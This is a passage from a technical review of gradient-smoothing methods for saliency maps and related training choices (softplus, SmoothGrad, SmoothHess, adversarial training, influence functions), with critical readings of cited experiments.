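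For a single unit, β-smoothing and SmoothGrad are almost the same. Suppose we subtract random noise ε from the unit's input z.

1. ReLU's slope at z − ε is 1 if ε is less than z, and 0 otherwise.
2. The average slope is therefore the probability that ε is less than z.
3. If ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with density β/(exp(βε/2) + exp(−βε/2))², this probability is σ(βz).
4. σ(βz) is the slope of softplus with parameter β.

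For β = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8. SmoothGrad adds its noise to the input x instead of z, so the unit's weight vector w scales the noise by ‖w‖. If the noise along w is logistic, the average slope equals the slope of softplus with parameter β/‖w‖. SmoothGrad uses Gaussian noise, which gives a very similar curve.

The identity extends to a network with one hidden layer, because the network's gradient is a sum over units, but each unit needs its own β, matched to the length of its weight vector. It fails for deeper networks because their gradients contain products of slopes. SmoothGrad averages these products, while the softplus copy smooths each slope separately and then multiplies them.

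SmoothGrad and the softplus copy give different slopes for ReLU(ReLU(x)) at x = 0. This function equals ReLU(x), so SmoothGrad gives a slope of 1/2 for any noise level. In the softplus copy, the inner slope is also 1/2, but the outer unit receives (log 2)/β, where its slope is 2/3, so the copy's slope is 1/3 for any β. The results differ because SmoothGrad averages gradients of the original network, in which both units switch on together, while the copy smooths each unit separately. In deeper layers, the noise has also passed through earlier activation functions and is no longer normal or logistic. Even so, Dombrowski's group found that the two methods produced similar-looking maps for deep networks.

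### SmoothDiff

SmoothGrad users must trade precision against computing time. In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) address this with SmoothDiff, which aims to compute the same average gradient more efficiently. Noise changes the masks in a ReLU network's gradient but not the weight matrices, so SmoothDiff computes expected derivatives only at the non-linearities and uses automatic differentiation to combine them with the rest. Hill and colleagues report that it is over 100 times faster than SmoothGrad.

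Breaking up an average this way is generally an approximation, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the factors are uncorrelated. For ReLU(ReLU(x)) at x = 0, multiplying the two average slopes gives 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2. How much this matters in a real network depends on how strongly its units switch together.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also avoids repeated sampling, by using a formula to soften the on/off decisions inside a network. Its method can be combined with SmoothGrad.

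### Tests against manipulated images

Dombrowski and colleagues tested smoothing on the images they had altered to produce a chosen explanation. As they lowered β, an altered image's map became less like the chosen explanation and more like the original image's map. This happened with all six explanation methods they had attacked. Raising the noise level of SmoothGrad had the same effect.

These images were made to manipulate the unsmoothed explanation, but an attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation instead. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran 100 targeted searches against each of the plain, SmoothGrad and β-smoothed versions of the gradient and LRP, using 10 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and β = 0.8 for β-smoothing. The smoothed maps were less similar to their targets than the plain maps were, even though the changes to the images were about as visible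 or more visible. The two kinds of smoothing gave similar protection. In a further comparison, β-smoothing made all six methods harder to manipulate.

The size of this benefit is uncertain because the searches were not equally long. For most methods, the searches against β-smoothing took smaller steps and ran for 200 or 500 steps, compared with 1,500 for the plain version. A smoother target may need fewer steps, but a longer search might also have done better. The results show that smoothing makes manipulation harder, but they don't show that it makes manipulation impossible.

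*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) gives theoretical and numerical evidence that averaging over Gaussian noise also makes saliency maps depend less on the randomness of training. This helps when the aim is to learn about the data or the task, but someone explaining a particular network may want to see how it differs from others.

### Explaining interactions between features

Some explanations need second derivatives to detect interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, as with "not" and "bad" in a film review. The Hessian measures these directly, but in a ReLU network it is zero almost everywhere, so it would show none.

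Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, propose Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives each feature i a score. The second finds how much of that score is due to feature j. For two different features and a baseline r, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αγ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(r + αγ(x − r)) dα dγ

Each feature also has its own score, Γᵢᵢ, and all the scores add up to f(x) − f(r). For a ReLU network, Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus in a copy of the trained network and compute the scores on that copy.

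They illustrate the method with XOR, a function that is 1 if exactly one of two features is on. One ReLU version is f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0 at (1, 1), as it does at (0, 0). The features seem to have no effect, although either one alone would raise the output to 1. The second derivative is zero away from the kinks, so sampling points on the ReLU network would normally miss the interaction. The softplus copy spreads each kink over a range of inputs, where sampling can detect it. As β grows, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ approach −0.35 and the features' own scores approach 0.35, which shows that each feature has a positive effect and that their interaction cancels these effects.

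A sharp bend is harder to find with a limited number of sample points. For a single unit, Janizek's group prove that the number of points sufficient for a given accuracy grows with β², so halving β cuts this bound to a quarter. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of interacting features in images, uses a smooth approximation other than softplus because it gave less noisy explanations.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, object to the softplus replacement. It smooths every unit inside the network separately, so β gives only coarse control over which inputs around x affect the result. They prefer to blur the network's output with normal noise and take the Hessian of the blurred function. Averaging the Hessians of noisy copies wouldn't work, because nearly all of them are zero. Instead, SmoothHess multiplies the noise by the gradient it produces:

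Hessian of the blurred function = average of ε∇f(x + ε)ᵀ / s²

If noise that raises one feature tends to come with a steeper slope for another, the two features interact. The formula also works for a single ReLU at z = 0. The slope is 1 when ε is positive and 0 otherwise, so the average of ε times the slope is about 0.4s, and dividing by s² gives a second derivative of about 0.4/s. For a ReLU network, this calculation requires only the gradients that SmoothGrad already computes.

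To compare the two approaches, Torop and colleagues trained a small network to memorize the function Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, a method that treats all directions equally should find an interaction of 2.5, the average of the four values. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at every noise level except the lowest, while the softplus Hessian was close to 2.5 only over a narrow range of β. This is a toy problem with two features, but it supports the criticism that softplus can weight some directions more than others.

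SmoothHess takes a lot of computation for large inputs because the number of entries in its matrix grows with the square of the number of input features. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the matrix has about 23 billion entries.

### Does a smoothed map explain a different function?

With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred network, whose output at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x. The blurred network can make different predictions from the real one and is not used to make decisions. SmoothGrad would also give nearly the same map for two networks that differ only in details finer than the noise. The same objection applies to β-smoothing, which explains a softplus copy of the network.

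Common variants lack this link to a blurred network. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging the absolute values of the gradients does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0, the ordinary average is 0, because slopes of 1 and −1 cancel, while the average of the absolute values is 1. They also note that SmoothGrad typically loses completeness.

A theorem can also apply to the blurred function rather than the original network. Myana and colleagues assume a continuous gradient in their analysis of ERIG, so for ReLU networks they state their results for the blurred function. In their experiments, ERIG helped about as much on ReLU-based networks as on smooth ones, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that improvement for the original ReLU network.

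### Measuring the explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues turned this objection into a measurement in their 2025 study of how ReLU affects the graininess of saliency maps. They treat a map as a mixture of waves of brightness. Low frequencies make up broad regions, and high frequencies make up changes from one pixel to the next. After replacing the pixels' scores with their ranks, they compute how the map's power is spread over the frequencies. The expected frequency is the average, weighted by power:

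EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where S(ω) is the share of power at frequency ω. A higher EF means a grainier map.

The study defines the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradient of the original network and that of the smoothed function, summed over the data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. Many methods never construct the smoothed function explicitly, so the study uses the absolute difference in EF between a method's map and the plain gradient map as a proxy for the gap.

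The table gives the average EF over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000, with the estimated gap in brackets. The first two networks are small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with softplus at β = 0.9. The other two are standard ImageNet networks. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer, then combines them into a coarse heatmap.

| Method | Small, ReLU | Small, softplus | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
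|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0.000) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 (0.005) | 0.204 (0.002) | 0.254 (0.009) | 0.224 (0.003) |
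| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |
| LRP | 0.394 (0.005) | undefined | 0.282 (0.019) | undefined |

(The study prints 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but only 0.133 fits the reported gap.)

On the small ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowered the EF by about a quarter and had the largest gap of any method. Grad-CAM had the largest gap on the other three networks. On the softplus network, there was little roughness left for SmoothGrad to remove. The softplus network's plain gradient was smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network, and its gap is zero because it needs no further smoothing. Mehrpanah's group conclude that changing the network can make explanations smoother without making them less faithful.

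A gap of zero means only that the map is faithful to the softplus network, which doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network. Smoother networks can also be less accurate. The main experiments stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy (60% for Imagenette, 70% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for Fashion-MNIST) to make the networks comparable. When the researchers removed this cap and trained on Imagenette for about 200 epochs (passes through the data), the smoother networks reached lower validation accuracy, and the effect of the activation on graininess was less clear.

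The proxy for the gap is also a weak measure of faithfulness. It compares how grainy two maps are, not which pixels they highlight. Shifting or rotating a map leaves the measure unchanged, which the study counts as an advantage, but the highlighted region could therefore move from the dog to the grass and the measured gap would still be zero. The small values for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT therefore don't show that these maps agree with the gradient. A large value is more informative, since two maps with very different EFs can't be the same.

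Design choices other than the activation also affected graininess. Batch normalization made maps considerably grainier, skip connections made them slightly grainier, and depth made little difference. In the vision transformer, the activation mattered less than the architecture. A version with GELU, trained from scratch on Imagenette, had an EF of 0.248, slightly higher than the 0.239 of a version with ReLU. The theory predicts the opposite, and the researchers suggest that their kernel-based argument may not apply to transformers.

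### The case for a local average

Smilkov et al. argue that when derivatives fluctuate rapidly, a local average of the gradient is more meaningful than its value at any one point. Consider f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(63x), a straight line with a small ripple. The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it makes the gradient swing between 0.37 and 1.63. SmoothGrad with s = 0.1 averages these gradients to almost exactly 1. The plain gradient predicts the change in output better for a step of 0.001, but the average predicts it better for a step of 0.5.

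Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues makes this reply precise. If we fit a linear model by least squares to the original network's outputs on many noisy copies of an input x, its slope for feature i is the covariance between that feature and the output, divided by the noise variance s². By Stein's lemma, this slope equals the average gradient when the noise is normal. SmoothGrad can therefore be read as both the exact gradient of a blurred network and the best linear summary of how the original network behaves around x. In the second reading, the explanation is of the original network, but at a scale the user has chosen.

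Torop's group provide evidence that the summary is useful. They chose random points within a given distance of an image and used several explanations to predict the output of a ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, at those points. The table shows the mean squared error for the score of the predicted class.

| Prediction from | Distance up to 0.25 | Distance up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 5.0 |
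| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.49 |
| Softplus gradient | 0.013 | 0.52 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.12 |

At both distances, SmoothGrad's error in predicting the behavior of the original ReLU network, not a blurred one, was at most about a tenth of the plain gradient's. SmoothGrad and the softplus gradient did about equally well. Adding second derivatives helped, and SmoothHess helped more than the softplus Hessian, even though Torop and colleagues tried only three noise levels for SmoothHess and more than 100 values of β for softplus.

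SmoothGrad was also better than the plain gradient at finding directions that affect the prediction. Moving each CIFAR-10 image a distance of 0.3 against the gradient of the predicted class's probability changed 59% of the predicted labels with the plain gradient and 72.5% with SmoothGrad. Moving the images in a random direction changed 1%.

The prediction results support light smoothing, but not necessarily the heavier smoothing that makes maps look clean. For a distance of 1, the largest noise level Torop's group tried was about 0.018 per value, far less than 10% to 20% of a pixel range of 0 to 1. Smoothing with heavier noise summarises the network's behaviour on visibly degraded images, which may have little to do with how it handles ordinary photographs.

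A user may also need the fine detail. Mehrpanah's group argue that a grainy map can reflect the model's reliance on individual pixels. If so, averaging out the grain would hide a real weakness. Smilkov's group acknowledge that the apparent noise might accurately describe the network, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still treats the question as open. Showing the plain and smoothed maps together, along with the noise level, would at least let the user see which features depend on that level.

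## Building and training smoother models

Developers who can still change the model can train a smoother network instead of smoothing the explanation. The plain gradient may then be stable enough, and it describes the function in use. This requires a new training run and often reduces accuracy somewhat. The new network may also rely on different features from the old one, so this approach is better suited to a bank that is still choosing a model than to one that must explain last year's loan decisions.

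### Softplus, weight decay and a curvature penalty

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* compares three changes to training, using the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 throughout. The first two are replacing ReLU with softplus and increasing weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step by an amount proportional to a setting λ. The third adds the squared norm of the Hessian to the loss:

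new loss = original loss + ζ · Σ ‖H(x)‖²,

where H(x) is the Hessian with respect to the input, the sum runs over the training images, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing H exactly would take one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues instead draw a random vector v whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and use

‖H‖² = average of ‖Hv‖², where Hv = ∇(v·∇f).

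This estimate works because products of different entries of v average to zero, leaving only the squared entries of H. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0) has a squared norm of 6. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives a vector with squared norm 10, and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives one with squared norm 2, which average to 6. Each estimate takes two backward passes, and using a single random vector per image gave a relative error of about 6%. The penalty requires a smooth activation because a ReLU network's Hessian is zero away from the kinks.

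The table shows some of the networks. Stability is the correlation between the gradient maps of a test image before and after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% or 2.5% of the pixel range.

| Weight decay λ | Activation | Penalty ζ | Test accuracy | Stability, 0.5% noise | Stability, 2.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0 | 85.8% | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 0 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 85.6% | 0.81 | 0.34 |
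| 0 | Softplus, β = 1 | 0 | 85.6% | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 0 | 88.6% | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 5 | 0 | 88.8% | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 1 | 0 | 86.8% | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 5 | 0.000001 | 88.3% | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 5 | 0.00001 | 87.8% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 0.005 | ReLU | 0 | 86.1% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 0.005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 86.1% | 0.91 | 0.64 |

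Moderate weight decay is the easiest choice, since it improved both accuracy and stability. From there, switching to softplus with β = 5 raised the stability under stronger noise from 0.45 to 0.53 without reducing accuracy. Adding the weaker Hessian penalty raised it further, to 0.73, but lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Using a much softer activation instead, with β = 1, raised stability only to 0.63 and lowered accuracy by two points compared with β = 5.

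The benefit of softplus depended on β and on the weights. Without weight decay, softplus with β = 1 nearly doubled stability under stronger noise and hardly changed accuracy. With weight decay of λ = 0.005, the ReLU network was about as stable as the β = 1 network trained without weight decay, and switching from ReLU to softplus with β = 10 raised stability by only 0.02. Without weight decay, β = 10 helped more under weak noise than under strong noise, as expected if a narrow transition only helps when the input moves a short distance.

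Other explanation methods also became more stable. Compared with a ReLU network without weight decay, combining weight decay (λ = 0.0005), softplus (β = 10) and the Hessian penalty (ζ = 0.000001) raised stability under the stronger noise from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. Softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less against noise that turned a few pixels black or white.

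Dombrowski and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. The maps use absolute values, so a pixel whose gradient changes only in sign counts as unchanged. The most important limitation is that the changes to the images were random, so the experiments don't show how well these networks would resist a directed search for changes that alter the maps.

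### Penalties on slopes and bends

Wang and colleagues, who derived the limit on how fast SmoothGrad's map can change, designed Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR) to work for ReLU networks too. SSR adds a multiple of the largest eigenvalue of the training-loss Hessian to the loss. This Hessian is nonzero even with ReLU, but it doesn't capture the abrupt gradient changes at ReLU's kinks. The eigenvalue takes little computation because, for ten classes, it comes from a 10 by 10 matrix instead of a 3,072 by 3,072 one.

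With two classes, the penalty shrinks the difference between the gradients of the two raw scores, especially for images the network classifies with low confidence. Despite its name, SSR therefore limits a ReLU network's steepness more than its bends.

Wang and colleagues tested SSR with directed searches on 500 CIFAR-10 images and a 20-layer residual network. The searches could change each pixel value by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives the gradient × input results, averaged over these limits by dividing the published areas under the curve by 3. IG-NORM, an older method, penalizes the largest change in integrated gradients that a search can find.

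| Training | Rank correlation of maps | Cosine distance between maps | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.23 | not given | not given |
| SSR | 0.74 | 0.15 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.18 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.92 | 0.04 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

IG-NORM gave by far the most stable maps, but the network trained with it misclassified half of its training images. SSR improved stability moderately. Its effect on accuracy is unclear, because the paper reports no accuracy for ordinary training and no test accuracy for any of the networks. Tripling the penalty did lower training accuracy, from 81% to 62%.

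The comparison also put adversarial training at a disadvantage. The altered training images could apparently differ from the originals by a distance of only 0.25 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is less than one brightness step in a single pixel. The paper acknowledges that adversarial training did much better when pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

The low-curvature networks of Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues limit both the curvature and the slope of each layer, because the curvature of the whole network depends on both. Their activation is softplus shifted to pass through zero, (1/β) log((1 + exp(βz))/2). Training adjusts β, and a penalty keeps it small. The shift matters because ordinary softplus equals (log 2)/β at zero, which grows without limit as β shrinks, while the shifted version approaches the line z/2. A second penalty limits the slope of batch normalization, and a constraint on the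 weights limits the slopes of the other layers.

On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer residual network built this way had roughly a quarter of the curvature of a standard one and nearly the same accuracy, about 77%. Its gradients were also more stable, and training took only slightly longer. This is a better tradeoff than most penalties achieve. But the method changes activations and slopes together, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the activation.

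### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimizes the average over the training images of

max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ with no entry larger than ε,

where L is the loss and y the correct label. For each batch of images, a search of several steps looks for the most harmful δ, and the network then learns from the altered images. With 40 search steps, each update takes about 40 extra gradient computations.

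The method aims to stabilise predictions, but there is reason to expect it to stabilise explanations too. For small ε, the worst change raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute entries of its input gradient, so training favours short gradients. Two short gradients can't be far apart, but they can still point in different directions. A heatmap depends on direction, so the benefit for explanations has to be measured.

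Wang and colleagues report such a measurement for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using a network trained against changes of up to 8 per pixel value. Under the same kind of directed search as before, the rank correlation of its maps averaged 0.90, compared with 0.58 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, and the cosine distance fell from 0.31 to 0.10. Both networks use ReLU, so a large improvement is possible without changing the activation, although the paper gives no accuracy for either network.

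In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) looked at more properties of the maps and proposed an addition to adversarial training. After the network's first block of layers, they blur each feature map (the grid of outputs from one filter) with a small Gaussian filter, mix the blurred maps with learned weights, and add the result to the originals. This blends values from neighbouring positions in the image but, unlike a smooth activation, leaves the corner of every ReLU as sharp as before.

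They compared ordinary, adversarial and blurred adversarial training on three datasets. The table gives their results for the plain gradient. The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 if all pixels have the same score and close to 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the total. Relative output stability (ROS) divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's raw scores. It takes the largest value found near each image, so lower is better.

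| Images | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini index | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, blurred | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, blurred | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
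| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, blurred | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but lowered accuracy by 10 points on the first two datasets and by over 25 on Imagenette. It also made the maps before and after random noise more similar. Blurring increased this similarity further, most of all on Imagenette.

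By the ROS measure, adversarial training made the explanations less stable. Blurring restored some of that stability, though almost none on CIFAR-10, and ordinary training still gave the most stable explanations on every dataset. The ranking was the same for integrated gradients, except possibly on CIFAR-10, where Bhusal and colleagues report the blurred network's value as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another. Only 4.16 is better than the 4.25 for ordinary training.

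The rise in ROS may reflect how the measure is calculated more than how the maps behave. Adversarial training makes a network's output change less when the image changes slightly, and ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the output. If the map changes half as much as before but the output changes only a third as much, ROS rises by 50%. The measure also divides each pixel's change by its original score in the map, so a sparse map, with many scores close to zero, can get a high ROS from tiny changes. The comparison under random noise is better evidence of whether sensor noise will alter a heatmap.

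Blurring did not clearly reduce faithfulness. On the pixel-removal test that Bhusal and colleagues used, switching from ordinary training to blurred adversarial training raised the plain gradient's score from 0.20 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.13 to 0.19 on Imagenette. The same switch lowered the score for integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST from 0.32 to 0.28.

Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision also rated plain gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Asked which map was easiest to understand, 58% chose the one from blurred adversarial training, 27% the one from adversarial training and 15% the one from ordinary training. On a five-point scale, their trust in the network's classification averaged 3.14 for blurred adversarial training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 2.02 for ordinary training. The ordinary networks were about 10 percentage points more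 accurate on both datasets, yet the students trusted them least, so clean maps can evidently raise trust in a network without showing that it is reliable.

### Smooth activations in adversarial training

In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues argue that ReLU weakens adversarial training because its slope changes abruptly, which gives poor gradients for finding adversarial images and updating the weights. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in ResNet-50 raised its ImageNet accuracy from 33.0% to 42.3% under attack and by 0.9 points on unaltered images. This is strong evidence that smooth activations help, because the rest of the architecture stayed the same and the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness did not appear.

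This result concerns predictions, however, and accuracy under attack doesn't measure how stable the networks' explanations are. A gradient could help an optimizer find a harmful image or a better set of weights without giving a stable heatmap. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU for computing the outputs but used the slope of softplus to compute gradients during training. This alone raised accuracy under attack by about 4 points. The finished network still had all of its kinks, so at least part of the benefit of smoothness came from better training and not from a smoother final function.

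### How much depends on the activation

If the activation were the deciding factor, networks with GELU or SiLU would consistently have more stable explanations than networks with ReLU. Myana and colleagues' study of ERIG allows a rough check. The table shows the relative change in the explanation divided by the relative change in the image, for the worst of 50 random changes to the image.

| Network | Activation | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | ERIG |
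|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 30.3 | 102.3 | 1.1 |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU and smooth | 23.1 | 24.1 | 2.2 |
| EfficientNet | SiLU | 18.8 | 17.0 | 1.3 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 20.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 42.1 | 40.3 | 0.8 |
| EVA-02 | SiLU | 134.2 | 16.8 | 1.6 |

With integrated gradients, the least stable network is EVA-02, which uses SiLU, and the pure ReLU network, ResNet101, is in the middle. With SmoothGrad, ResNet101 is by far the least stable. It was also the least stable in the directed search on integrated gradients, where EVA-02 scored only 66, about half its figure for random changes. A few extreme images probably inflate the random figures, whereas the directed figures are medians, which would explain why EVA-02 scored lower in the directed search.

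ERIG improved on integrated gradients by a factor of 28 for ResNet101 and 11 for MobileNetV4, compared with factors from 4 to 84 for the smooth networks. ERIG's weights explain why it does not need a smooth activation. Feature i gets the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for that feature and τ is the temperature, which Myana and colleagues set to 3. Suppose two features have gradients of 0.1 and 0.01. The first then gets only 0.3% more weight than the second, although its gradient is ten times as large. If a kink swapped the two gradients, the shares would hardly change. When the squared gradients are small compared with τ, ERIG thus suppresses differences between gradients whatever their cause, and the success of the method says little about how smooth a network is.

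Even the columns for the other two methods don't isolate the effect of the activation, because the networks differ in other ways. ResNet101 is a convolutional network with batch normalization, which Mehrpanah and colleagues found makes saliency maps grainier, while ViT-Base, DeiT3 and EVA-02 are transformers with a different kind of normalization. The networks also differ in size, training and the size of the images they received. The image sizes can be inferred from two of the published measures, one of which is the other divided by the length of the change to the image. Their ratio implies images about 224 pixels wide for ResNet101, 384 for ViT-Base and 448 for EVA-02.

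A controlled comparison would change only the activation function and keep the architecture, data, image size, normalization, weight decay and training schedule the same. Because individual runs vary, it would train several networks per activation, using the same set of initial weights for each activation, and compare them at similar test accuracy. It would also report how quickly the trained networks' gradients change with the input, since larger weights can cancel the effect of a smooth activation. It would test the explanation maps with both random input changes and directed searches for changes that alter the maps, searching equally thoroughly for each activation. The measure used to compare maps would ignore the overall size of the scores.

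Two experiments meet much of this standard. Dombrowski and colleagues compared ReLU and softplus networks with the same architecture and weight decay, but they trained only one network per setting and tested only random noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues rounded ReLU's corner to different degrees and trained ten networks for each, but they measured how grainy the maps were instead of how stable they were.

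The softplus results allow a rough guess about GELU, whose second derivative peaks at the same height as that of softplus with β = 3.2. In the small CIFAR-10 network with moderate weight decay, stability under the stronger noise was 0.45 for ReLU, 0.53 for softplus with β = 5 and 0.63 with β = 1. If peak curvature is a fair guide, GELU would fall between 0.53 and 0.63. That would improve on ReLU, but by less than the Hessian penalty did in the same network. The estimate does not extend to a transformer with a hundred times as many weights, which could sharpen the bend again.

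## Smoothness when predictions are attributed to training data

A saliency map is stable if the slope of the output changes slowly as the input moves. Removing a training example changes the network's parameters rather than the test input, so training data attribution depends on how smoothly the training loss varies with the parameters, and how smoothly the trained network varies with the importance of each example in training. Softplus makes a network smooth in both its input and its parameters, but thousands of training steps can still amplify a tiny difference in the data until the resulting networks are very different.

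### The second derivative in influence functions

Influence functions estimate that removing a training example with loss gradient u shifts the parameters by H⁻¹u/N, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss and N is the number of training examples. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) explains that the average training loss must be twice differentiable and strongly convex, so that H exists and has an inverse. The formula also approximates the loss gradient as linear in the parameters near the minimum.

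A ReLU network only partly meets the first condition. As long as no unit switches on or off for any training example, the loss is as smooth in the parameters as the loss function allows, but the gradient can jump when a unit switches. The Hessian exists at almost every parameter setting, but it reflects only the curvature within the current region, not the gradient jumps at the region's boundaries.

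A model with one parameter w shows how badly this can go wrong. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which for a suitable training example is max(0, 1 − w), or ReLU applied to 1 − w. Suppose we have ten identical examples and a weight decay term of 0.05w², so the training loss is 0.05w² + max(0, 1 − w). Its slope is negative just below w = 1 and positive just above, so the minimum is at the kink. Removing one example shrinks the hinge part to 0.9 · max(0, 1 − w), but the minimum stays at 1.

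The influence formula can give a very different answer. The Hessian is 0.1, all of it from weight decay. Using the hinge's slope just below the kink, −1, gives a predicted shift of −1/(0.1 × 10) = −1, which would take w from 1 to 0. Using the slope just above the kink, 0, happens to give the right prediction. Replacing the hinge with softplus with β = 100 solves the problem. The minimum moves slightly, to 1.022, and the Hessian there is about 9.3 because it now includes the bend. The predicted shift is −0.0011 and the actual one is −0.0012. Smoothing too much, with β = 1, moves the minimum to 2.24, so even a perfect estimate would describe a noticeably different model.

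Many small kinks can also add up to curvature that the Hessian misses. For example, the average of max(0, w − t) over 1,000 evenly spaced values of t between 0 and 1 has a slope that rises almost steadily from 0 to 1 as w increases from 0 to 1, but its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the kinks. In a ReLU network, the Hessian does include the curvature that comes from the loss function, so the error may be smaller than in these examples.

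### What the missing bound implies

Katende proved with a one-unit example that no single constant limits how fast a ReLU network's loss gradient changes across all parameter settings. This rules out any proof of accurate attribution that relies on such a bound. Attributions can still be accurate, because the bound would have to hold for all parameter settings and training visits only some of them. The loss gradient also jumps more in this example than it is likely to in a well-trained network. With squared loss, the jump in the loss gradient equals the prediction error times the jump in the output gradient. A single unit outputs 0 at its kink, so the error there is as large as the label. In a larger network, other units can bring the output close to the label, which makes the jump in the loss gradient close to zero.

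Katende suggests replacing the Hessian with the generalized Jacobian, a set that contains the slopes on both sides of a kink and every slope in between. If every member of this set for the training step has a norm of at most ρ < 1 throughout a region, each step multiplies the distance between two training runs that stay in the region by at most ρ. But the training step jumps at a kink in the loss, so the condition holds only in regions without such kinks. The theorem doesn't cover cases where removing an example sends training across a kink.

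### When influence estimates fail

Experiments are needed to determine whether kinks matter in practice. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the actual effect of removing a training example, which they measured by continuing to train the finished network without that example.

The first experiments used Iris, a set of 150 flowers described by four measurements each, because the networks were small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, so the straight-line approximation probably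 held over a shorter range in deeper networks.

The table shows their rank correlations for some larger networks. The first two columns of figures are for networks trained with weight decay.

| Network and data | Test image with highest loss | Test image with median loss | Highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
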